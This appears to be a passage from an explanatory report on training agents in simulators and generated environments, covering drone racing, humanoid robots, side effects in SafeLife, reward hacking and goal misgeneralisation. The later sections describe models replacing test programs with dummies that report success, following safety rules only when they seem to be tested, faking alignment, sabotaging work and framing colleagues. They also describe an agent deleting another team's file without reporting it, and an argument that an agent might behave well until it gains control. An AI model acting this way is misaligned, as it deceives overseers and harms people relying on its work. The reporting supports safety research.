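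SIMA 2 still has trouble with very long tasks that need many steps of reasoning and checking. Its memory is short because it has to react quickly, and it struggles with precise movements and complicated scenes. It is also noticeably worse than people at combat and hunting. To catch a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch and approach from downwind, and if the deer bolts, the player must make split-second decisions to chase it. Much smaller networks trained for a single purpose already make decisions that fast on physical machines.

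### Why simulated skills fail on real machines

Sim-to-real transfer means using a policy learned in simulation on a physical machine. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) attributes most of the difficulty for racing drones to two differences. A real drone doesn't move exactly like the simulated one, because airflow and motors are hard to model. It also has to estimate its position from imperfect sensors, while a simulator has exact positions for everything. A policy that has learned to turn at the last possible moment may hit a gate if a real motor responds a few hundredths of a second late.

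Domain randomisation can cover such differences between a simulated machine and the real one. If the designers estimate a motor's thrust at 100 units and vary it by 30% in either direction during training, a real motor that produces 85 units is within the policy's training range.

Adapting a simulation-trained policy to a real machine uses measurements from that machine. Kaufmann and colleagues first flew their drone, Swift, with a policy trained in simulation, while an external motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They used the recordings to build statistical models of the errors in the simulator and the drone's own sensors, added these models to the simulator, and trained the policy further in it. The corrections were specific to that drone, its sensors and the track, so a different setting would need new measurements.

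### Drone racing against human champions

Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise, around a 75-metre indoor lap with seven gates. During the races, it used only its own sensors and computer. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower. Swift's skill clearly transferred, but Swift also failed in ways that would be dangerous near people. It couldn't detect its opponent or recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could disrupt its vision.

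Swift flew in a laboratory, but in April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, where the organisers supplied the drones and prohibited external tracking. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes this as the first time an AI-controlled drone had beaten a human pilot in an international racing competition. The drone reached 28 metres per second, or about 100 kilometres per hour. It won its first two heats against human pilots, who did not finish. The official results of the final show no finishing time for either side.

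The drone described in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) used one neural network to find the gates in images from a single camera. Another, with only three layers of 64 neurons, sent commands to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained this control network with RL in a simplified simulator, randomising most of the drone's physical properties by 40% or more. During the fastest lap, some measured forces differed from the simulator's standard model by more than 30%, but the drone remained stable.

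The team also compared the simulator's predictions with real flights. Simulated finishing times were close to real ones, but simulated crash rates were less accurate. In simulation, every control network completed about 90% of its runs. The network that won the individual time trial crashed in two of its seven real flights, both times because the forces exceeded what the drone's accelerometer could measure. The simulator also didn't accurately represent errors in estimating position from camera images. A developer can therefore use simulation to predict how well a skill will work when it succeeds, but still underestimate how often it will fail.

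The Delft drone weighs only 966 grams, but a collision at its top speed of 28.2 metres per second could badly injure someone, whatever task it was performing. Its kinetic energy at that speed is ½ × 0.966 × 28.2² ≈ 385 joules, about the same as that of a 10-kilogram weight after a fall of nearly 4 metres.

At the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim beat an AI drone in the final by five heats to four. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that the AI drone clipped a gate in the deciding heat and couldn't recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from nearby drones can make the team's drone lose control. The best AI drones can thus match or beat champions' speed, but people are still better at recovering from mistakes.

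### Sharing space with others

A policy that performs excellently on an empty track can still be dangerous when other aircraft are present. The Delft drone had no way to detect other aircraft, and in a race between four AI drones it flew into another team's drone while trying to lap it. In the four-drone race in January 2026, two drones clipped gates almost immediately, another spiralled off course, and only one completed the track.

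*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) investigates how training affects collisions between racing drones. In simulation, four copies of a policy trained alone had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate, because they all took the same line through it. Training four policies together solved the problem only when they raced against the policies they had trained with. Each had adapted to the others' routes, and when it raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average.

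Training against varied opponents produced a more general skill. The most successful policy trained against earlier versions of itself and a fixed group of 20 others, including some that flew as fast as possible and ignored the other drones. When copies of this policy raced each other, its crash rate averaged 23% across races of different sizes, compared with 78% for policies trained alone. In mixed races it was only 0.03 seconds per lap slower. However, it had trained in groups of four, and in races with eight drones it completed only 56% of the course on average.

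Geles and colleagues then raced the policy on real drones, without further training, against the Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper. The policy completed all five one-on-one races, whereas Schaepper crashed often and completed 53% of the course on average. The two drones touched once in mid-air. A motion-capture system continuously gave the policy the position and speed of every drone. Without such a system, a drone would have to estimate these with its own cameras, which can't see in every direction. The result therefore doesn't yet show that the policy could fly a drone safely in a crowded public space.

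### Humanoid robots

Robots that walk and handle objects have to keep their balance while pushing, lifting or reaching. *Zero-HLM* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs a real scene, including parts that move, inside a physics simulator. Software then adapts example movements to many arrangements of the robot and the objects, producing training demonstrations without anyone operating the real robot. Across five settings that tested how well the skills generalised, the physical robot's overall success rate rose from 23% to 69% with no additional real demonstrations.

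*HuG* (2026) uses simulation to teach a humanoid robot to grasp objects. Its software generates examples of the robot reaching for objects and includes the robot's controller in the simulation, so that it selects only postures the robot can achieve. Without any real-world demonstrations, a physical Unitree G1 humanoid learned to look for a partly hidden object, move its whole body into position and pick it up. The skill also worked with unfamiliar objects, at new heights and in everyday scenes.

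These results weaken the argument that a robot must practise each skill in the real world before it can be useful or dangerous there. But the robots are still far from reliable. A 69% success rate means that nearly a third of attempts fail, and it doesn't separate harmless failures, such as missing a cup, from dangerous ones, such as falling on someone.

### Where transfer is still weak

The more steps a task has, the more chances a robot has to fail. If a task needed three actions in a row, each with a 69% chance of success, and failures were independent, the robot would complete it only 0.69³ ≈ 33% of the time. Recovering from mistakes would raise this figure, but the racing drones could not do that. An agent that can notice a dropped object and pick it up again will be better at completing long tasks, including harmful ones.

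The drone races also provide little evidence about contact with people. The human competitors flew their drones remotely, and every drone followed the same route through the same gates. A pedestrian may stop, turn back or reach out to touch the machine. Training against many kinds of drone made collisions less likely, but that result may not extend to people, and a bump that is harmless between two small aircraft could seriously injure someone's face.

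Rare events are hard to simulate and to count. The most reliable control network that Bahnam and colleagues used in Abu Dhabi succeeded in 88% of 43 flights. Even if all 43 had succeeded, the true failure rate could have been as high as about 7%, using the standard 95% confidence limit of roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that dangerous failures happen less than once in a thousand flights would take about 3,000 flights without such a failure.

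Developers may also fail to anticipate a problem that affects the real machine. On the Delft team's drone, long camera cables sometimes bent during hard manoeuvres and touched other electronics, which corrupted the images. The drone could complete the course with half its images damaged, but on one flight, with three-quarters of them damaged, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through one gate and crashed into the next.

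## What do agents learn from errors and omissions in generated environments?

The bending cables, which the Delft drone's developers had not foreseen, made a good skill less reliable. Mistakes in a simulator can also affect which behaviour an agent learns. Trial and error strengthens whatever raises the score, including behaviour that works only because of a fault in the simulator. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well in a way the designers did not intend. It differs from goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the reward function is correct.

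### From a boat race to hide and seek

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. People play it to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI had included the game in a test of racing ability because it assumed the score would reflect racing.

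Awarding points along the way helps an agent learn, but DeepMind (2020) explains that these points can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". This means that every situation has a value, and the reward for a move is the change in that value. Ignoring discounting, a boat that earns 5 points by moving from a place worth 10 to a place worth 15 loses them when it returns, so driving in a circle earns nothing. By contrast, the CoastRunners targets gave points again on every lap.

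The faults in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment took much longer to appear than the boat's problem, which anyone could see after watching for a minute. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a game between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The hiders earned a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. Neither team earned points for touching the objects.

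After about 25 million rounds, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and within 10 million more the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them. The team expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million rounds in total, the seekers started climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so a seeker could move a box while standing on it by holding on to it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

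Baker and colleagues found other exploits. Some hiders ran out of the arena behind a shield of boxes, and some agents took advantage of inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

Random levels did not prevent any of this. The fault that allowed box-riding was in a movement rule that every level shared, and agents trained on varied levels learn tricks that work in all of them. When the team reduced the randomness, the agents developed fewer of the successive strategies, so the variety that produced the general skills may also have helped the seekers reach the exploit.

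A real robot cannot push itself across a floor while standing on a box, so box-riding would be useless to it. Exploits of simulated physics will usually make an agent worse at its job outside the simulator. Learning to fool a grader or get around a restriction is more worrying, because graders and restrictions also exist outside simulators.

### Why automatic generation makes faults harder to catch

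Each XLand agent in the final generation practised on 3.4 million tasks. At a minute per task, a person would need about six and a half years without a break to watch them all. Developers can inspect a sample of the tasks, but it may not include a rare fault.

With domain randomisation, a fault in one maze out of 10,000 would hardly matter, since the agent would seldom meet it. A generator that selects levels by regret can make the same fault common. In the maze with one gap in the wall, practice had brought the agent's score to 0.78 and its regret down to 0.02. If a fault in that maze let an agent slip through a corner and score 0.98, regret would rise to 0.20, because the best possible score includes scores earned by cheating. The generator would then tend to keep selecting that maze. PAIRED would do this as soon as its antagonist found the fault, and ACCEL would also make edited copies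 of the maze, many with the same fault.

Agents can also exploit errors in learned world models. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom, where it had to dodge fireballs. In one version, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the imitation monsters from firing. It did extremely well in the learned world but about as badly as a random player in the real game. Adding randomness to the network's predictions made the trick harder to use, and the resulting agent did much better in the real game.

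Newer world models look far more realistic, but agents can exploit the same sort of errors in them. Objects in Genie 4 may not persist while out of sight. An agent that earns reward for clearing rubbish off a path might therefore learn to look away until the rubbish disappears. A programmer who notices such a trick in an ordinary simulator can correct the faulty rule, but a world model has no such rule, so developers have to retrain the network or detect the trick some other way.

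Faulty graders can cause reward hacking even in a perfect simulation. OpenAI warned in a 2016 post that a neural network used as a reward function could give high scores to behaviour that corresponds to no sensible goal. SIMA 2's automatic training relies on this kind of grader, a Gemini model that scores videos of the agent's attempts. If an object rolls behind a crate, the model might score a failed attempt as a success. Over many rounds of training, the agent could learn to cause such errors, and its developers would not be able to detect this from the scores.

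Graders that run fixed tests are more dependable, but agents find ways round them too. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on programming exercises with deliberate loopholes. In one group of exercises, they varied how the tests ran to try to ensure that no single trick worked every time. Both models found one anyway, by replacing a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. The researchers had missed this trick even though they were thinking specifically about loopholes, so similar flaws may be more likely in environments that nobody examines.

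### What the simulator leaves out

Harm can also result when a simulator and its grader work as intended. If no training level contains a bystander, nothing in training teaches a rescue drone to keep clear of one. Adding bystanders is not enough if hitting them doesn't affect the score.

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a game to measure what agents do to things their reward function leaves out. The game uses a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three, so a single change can make a whole pattern collapse or spread. The agent moves through software-generated levels, adding and removing cells. It earns one point for each unwanted red cell it removes and three for each blue target square it fills. Green patterns, many of them fragile, don't affect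 the score.

Write V(s) for the points that the board s is worth. The reward for a step from s to s′ is

R = V(s′) − V(s),

apart from one extra point for reaching the exit. An agent that undoes its work loses what it gained, so it cannot earn points by going in circles as the CoastRunners boat did. The damage in SafeLife comes from what the reward function omits.

Wainwright and Eckersley measure the damage by letting the game run for 1,000 more steps after the agent has finished and recording how often each square holds a green cell. They do the same with a copy of the level in which the agent never acted. The side-effect score is roughly how much green pattern one would have to move, and how far, to turn one record into the other. Without the comparison to inaction, the score would include changes the agent didn't cause, because the board also changes by itself.

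They trained some agents without any safety incentive and others with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives average results on 100 test levels for each task, with damage as a share of the maximum the agent could have caused.

| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Task completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove red patterns | 0 | 76% | 27% |
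| Remove red patterns | 1 | 70% | 19% |
| Remove red patterns | 2 | 53% | 10% |
| Fill blue squares | 0 | 48% | 35% |
| Fill blue squares | 1 | 42% | 21% |
| Fill blue squares | 2 | 27% | 13% |
| Walk to the exit | 0 | 64% | 62% |
| Walk to the exit | 0.1 | 6.7% | 65% |

Early in training, damage fell by 30–50% as the agents learned to concentrate on their tasks. After that, they got better at the tasks but no safer. Some of the remaining damage came from clumsiness, but more came from the agents having nothing to gain by being careful. For example, the easiest route to the exit often led through a fragile green pattern, and a more skilful agent would take that route more efficiently.

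The penalty reduced damage on the first two tasks but also lowered performance. When agents had to walk to the exit, even a mild penalty stopped most of them from reaching it and did not reduce damage. These agents had no memory and easily got stuck in loops, so more capable agents might have handled the penalty better.

The penalty for changing the environment from its starting state did the most harm in levels where some cells keep producing new yellow patterns at random. The new growth counted as a change, so agents destroyed it. In the removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised disturbance of the yellow patterns from 9%, about the level of measurement noise, to 91%. A household robot with the same kind of penalty might try to stop people from moving their own chairs.

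Wainwright and Eckersley rule out penalising damage to green cells directly because it would defeat the purpose of the test. Outside a game there are too many possible side effects to list, and an agent that has learned to avoid one may be just as careless with everything else. In SafeLife, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tries a more general remedy, a penalty that encourages the agent to preserve its ability to achieve an unrelated goal.

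### What counts as good behaviour in an invented world

All these penalties assume that someone can tell which behaviour is bad, but in an open-ended world this may be unclear. Suppose developers reward agents for gathering virtual food and let them compete for it. The agents may learn to form coalitions, invent ways to communicate and hoard supplies. The food is worthless, and the developers want the general ability that the competition produces. Hoarding deprives no real person of anything, so it is hard to say why a grader should penalise it.

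If hoarding was rewarded in nearly every situation during a long period of training, it could become a lasting motive. If a company then gave the agent a little extra training to manage a budget, the agent could lose the motive, or it could learn that the best way to accumulate resources in the long run is to behave well until it has more control. On this argument, overseers should care less about individual acts in the simulation than about the motives those acts reinforce.

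The hide-and-seek experiment supports the first part of the argument. Baker and colleagues describe box-riding as an unwanted behaviour, but it helped the seekers earn reward under the physics of their simulation. It looks wrong only to someone who wanted the simulated world to resemble a real one.

SafeLife is a partial counterexample. Its measure of damage works in an abstract world without people because it only compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent. However, Wainwright and Eckersley had to decide that disturbing a green pattern was damage and that removing a red one was a success. They call their measure a heuristic that fits human intuition in this game.

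Developers can often decide whether a behavior is undesirable by considering the agent's purpose. For example, crowding a simulated walker is undesirable in a rescue drone because of how it would affect a real walker. This approach works much less well for an agent meant to be useful for almost anything than for a drone with one job, so the argument is strongest for the most open-ended training.

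The claim that motives would survive later training is harder to assess. Baker and colleagues gave their hide-and-seek agents further training on five new tasks in the same kind of world. On three of the tasks, the agents learned faster and reached higher final scores than two comparison groups. But on building a shelter, which hiders had practised for hundreds of millions of rounds, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch. So even a heavily rewarded skill can be of little help in a similar task. However, the networks were small, and the tests measured skills, not motives. A motive such as hoarding could also persist because it is useful in more situations than any particular skill.

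### Does cheating carry over to new tasks?

An agent that learns a specific exploit, such as a seeker that learns to ride boxes, might also learn something more general, such as to look for loopholes. The best evidence on this comes from language models, mainly on programming tasks, where researchers can plant loopholes and count how often a model uses them.

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of loophole. The group first tried RL, but models from the Qwen 3 family learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless instructed to look for them. The group then trained models on 371 examples of successful cheating that covered 13 of the types and tested the models on the other 13.

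When instructed to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20b each exploited about 35% of the unfamiliar ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still did so in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The models were about equally able to cheat in new ways, but only GPT-OSS had developed much of a tendency to do it unasked. Testing only ability, or only one family of models, would miss this difference.

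*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines a wider range of loopholes in four "vulnerability games". A model could earn extra reward by following safety rules only in situations that looked like tests, by copying text to score higher on an automatic measure of quality, by altering a score it could access, or by overstating its confidence in its answers. Models often discovered these strategies through RL without instructions to look for them. The strategies carried over to other tasks in what the study calls "structured but limited ways".

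The same study found that a model could learn to cheat from the answers of another model that cheated. In several cases, cheating was harder to remove from models that had learned it through RL than from models that had copied it. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved while cheating became more common, so developers who monitored only the usual scores could have concluded that training was going well.

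In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, cheating also partly generalized to new environments. Unlike EleutherAI, they had little trouble getting models to cheat through RL, perhaps because they used different models and introduced the exercises in a planned order. After training, both models cheated more often in environments they had not trained in, including a chess game against a strong program. In one new environment, which tested whether a model would take more processors than it was allowed, GPT-OSS cheated in a different way than the researchers had expected.

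But the models also missed loopholes that seemed obvious to the researchers. They often tried one trick and then gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of techniques and a mild preference for using them. A model with a strong general drive to maximise reward should have searched new environments more thoroughly. The researchers also think they may not have trained the models for long enough, and nearly all their training environments involved software.

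### Does cheating lead to wider misconduct?

A model that cheats on programming tests could also start to misbehave in other ways. Some Anthropic researchers had earlier studied in a controlled setting whether simple gaming of a task could lead to tampering with the reward itself. In a November 2025 study, another Anthropic team, MacDiarmid and colleagues, gave a model information about possible cheats, either in its instructions or through specially written documents. They then trained it with RL in programming environments that the company used to train its real products. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also pretended in unrelated tests to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work.

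The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The models were trained on programming-contest problems with three loopholes. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. Under most training settings, all four models learned to use them anyway. In the other version, the models first read about 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and other documents that described the loopholes. After RL, both Olmo models cheated regularly, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

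The researchers then ran six tests of wider misconduct on the models that had learned to cheat. In the version with documents, the models' average rates were between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of this came from one test of whether a model would frame a colleague. The model with the 12.8% average framed the colleague in 65% of cases but averaged about 2.4% on the other five tests. That model's increase is less certain than it looks, because a comparison model trained in the same environments with the loopholes closed had become slightly worse as well.

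The documents may also have contributed to the misconduct, since two of the four models did worse on the misconduct tests after reading them, before any RL. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the instructions about loopholes, three models misbehaved more than before, while the largest, GPT-OSS 120b, misbehaved less.

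Yudelson and Ivanov did not tell their models about the loopholes, and found almost no wider misconduct. The models scored close to zero on the same six tests, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitoring system, as it had before training. They then tried to provoke misconduct by telling a model partway through training, in the strongest terms, that cheating was unacceptable. Cheating dropped briefly and then returned, but the model still behaved normally in the misconduct tests. However, both models do become broadly harmful after training on examples of insecure code.

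The documents may explain part of the disagreement. A model that has read thousands of articles about reward hacking may come to see it as one trait of a badly behaved AI. When RL then rewards cheating, the model may take on the rest of that character. A model that finds loopholes by itself may learn only how to exploit them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could have the opposite effect, using about 56,000 that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These documents did not protect models from wider misconduct after they learned to cheat.

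InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that a later Anthropic study, published in August 2026, found that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. On balance, the evidence indicates that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct but often doesn't, and that the outcome depends partly on the model and its prior knowledge of cheating.

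Whether a game or robot agent could adopt the character of a cheat depends on how it works. The small network that steered the Delft drone was never trained on text about cheating, so it could hardly do so. SIMA 2 might, because it is built on a Gemini language model. The programming experiments will become more relevant to physical machines as developers put more language models into robots.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 language-model agents that could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had passed the automatic check, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Among agents that had seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier work to look at, compared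 with 32% of agents that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A cheat that one agent discovers in a shared simulation could therefore spread to many others before the developers correct the fault.

### How often current agents cheat

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) concludes that modern agents often cheat on automated tests, sometimes against explicit instructions. Many reason openly about fooling the grader.

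Cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan compared 20 of them in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Two models cheated in more than half their runs, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

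Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary to complete a task, so some of these cases resemble the damage in SafeLife. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

These rates do not isolate the effect of generated environments, because the models differ in size, training data and safety training, and Gray Swan tested finished products without varying their training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to identifying a cause by comparing two related models on the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more RL, cheated substantially more than DeepSeek-V3. But that comparison concerns RL in general. To measure the effect of automatic generation, researchers would have to train copies of the same model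 for equally long, some on tasks that people had checked individually and others on unchecked tasks from a generator.

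## Can an agent keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal in a new setting?

An agent can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal even if its simulator has no faults and its grader scores every attempt correctly. This is called goal misgeneralisation. One example is the maze mouse that ran to the upper right corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

CoinRun, a simple platform game, makes it easy to tell this failure from incompetence and from reward hacking. The character starts at the left of the level and has to get past lava and monsters to reach a coin worth ten points. Suppose the coin is always at the right end during training but is then moved to the middle. An incompetent agent falls into the lava. A reward-hacking agent exploits a bug that awards the points without the coin. An agent with a misgeneralised goal clears every obstacle, runs past the coin and reaches the far wall with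 no points.

Reward hacking earns a high score, while goal misgeneralisation earns a low one in the new setting. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) traces the difference to the feedback. Reward hacking occurs when the grader gives some behaviour the wrong score, whereas goal misgeneralisation can occur even when every training score is right, because the scores fit more than one goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an agent can have both problems if its designers reward slightly the wrong thing and it then learns a goal that differs from what they rewarded.

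Making an agent more skilled may not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then rating those results. Better predictions make the agent more competent, but if it rates the wrong results highly, they also make it more effective at bringing those results about.

### Early examples

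In the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained agents on generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agents had learned to handle new obstacles because the training levels varied the terrain and monsters. But the coin's position never varied, so the agents couldn't tell whether the points were for reaching the coin or the end of the level.

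"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" would both explain this behaviour, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which fits "run to the right". But its value function, its estimate of future reward, was highest just before the wall. Its behaviour and its estimates matched different unintended goals, so a developer who inspected only the estimates would have misjudged what the agent would do.

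Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further.

In another of these experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the rounds the researchers counted. That was a mistake if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, but the agent could not have learned their preference from the training levels.

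Shah and colleagues found a more harmful case in an agent that other researchers had trained. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it wasn't given, gaining points for each correct sphere and losing points for each wrong one. In training, a partner that followed the correct order often accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. When Shah and colleagues paired it with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and losing points, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

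With its view turned upside down instead, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing in this game usually scores about zero, so losing its skills hurt the agent's score less than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their other examples to produce goal misgeneralisation. Such examples prove that it can happen but give little idea of how often it does.

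### When training cannot tell two goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formalizes these cases by comparing a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the top left corner. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that requires nearly the same behaviour as the true goal during training. U(π, θ) is policy π's average score on level θ under the true goal, and P(π, θ) is its average score under the proxy goal.

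A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximises P(π, θ) also maximises U(π, θ). If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so training on that level never discourages a mouse from heading for the corner. A maze with the cheese walled in is also non-distinguishing, because every policy scores zero there.

A level is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that maximises P(π, θ) achieves a U more than C below the maximum possible. For example, when the cheese is in the middle of the maze, a mouse can run to the corner and stay there without reaching the cheese.

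The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in use, with α smaller than β. Goal misgeneralisation is most likely to be a problem when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

An idealised example ignores speed and gives 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 0.5% of training levels. A policy of always going to the corner then has an average score of

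0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 0 = 0.995.

The best possible score is 1. Training never reaches perfection, so suppose the developers accept any policy within 0.01 of the best. The corner policy passes, and its rare failures look like ordinary clumsiness. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the levels that the mouse meets in use, the same policy scores

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10.

The paper's first theorem generalises this example. Let ε be the tolerance, 0.01 here, and let all scores lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π for which

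U(π, training) ≥ best possible − ε,

P(π, use) = best possible,

U(π, use) < best possible − βC.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly on every level. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In use, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

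The theorem applies to ordinary RL with domain randomisation, which aims to maximise the average score on a fixed mix of levels. It shows only that a misgeneralising policy can pass, not that training will find one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for cases where both goals lead to the same best policies in every training situation.

### How a search for regret exposes the proxy goal

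Unsupervised environment design (UED) can change the original mix of levels. The corner policy has a regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's, of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere. A designer that maximises regret would therefore choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, raising the policy's average regret from 0.005 to 1. The designer needs no information about where the mouse is heading or whether corners matter.

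The second theorem concerns policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible:

max over Λ of Regret(π, Λ) ≤ min over π′, max over Λ, of Regret(π′, Λ) + ε,

where Λ is any mix of the available levels. Every such policy satisfies

U(π, use) ≥ best possible − ε.

The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. A single policy can then be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε loses at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in use. In the example, it would score at least 0.99 where the corner policy scored 0.10.

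A bad policy may pass under the first theorem but never under the second, however rare the revealing levels were in the original mix. The researchers also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix must have a worst-case regret of at most ε. Developers who want protection against every possible shift therefore need a policy with low worst-case regret, whatever method they use to get it.

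A designer that simply minimises the agent's score gives no such protection. When the researchers tested one in the maze with the cheese in the corner, in most settings about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The resulting agents did badly even on familiar kinds of maze.

### Three maze experiments

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also tests the theory on three games in 13-by-13 mazes. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomisation with PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them.

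The practical estimate of regret was the best score so far on a level minus the agent's current average. A second measure used the exact best possible score, found by working out the best route. This is feasible only because the mazes are small and the rules are known.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
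| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% | All worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% | Worked at some shares too low for domain randomisation |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% | ACCEL did better with exact regret but worse with estimated regret |

With exact regret, ACCEL was highly robust in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In most cases the regret-based methods worked as the theory predicts, by selecting distinguishing levels far more often than chance. Agents that failed still performed well on ordinary levels and scored well by the proxy goal, so simple incompetence does not explain their failures.

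The regret-based methods took nearly twice as long to run because the agent also had to try out levels it didn't train on. Running domain randomisation for the extra time would not have achieved the same result. In Cheese on a Dish, longer training helped when one level in 1,000 was distinguishing, but when such levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation were less effective than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

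In Keys and Chests, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns points. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that still picked up every key wasted time on keys it would never use.

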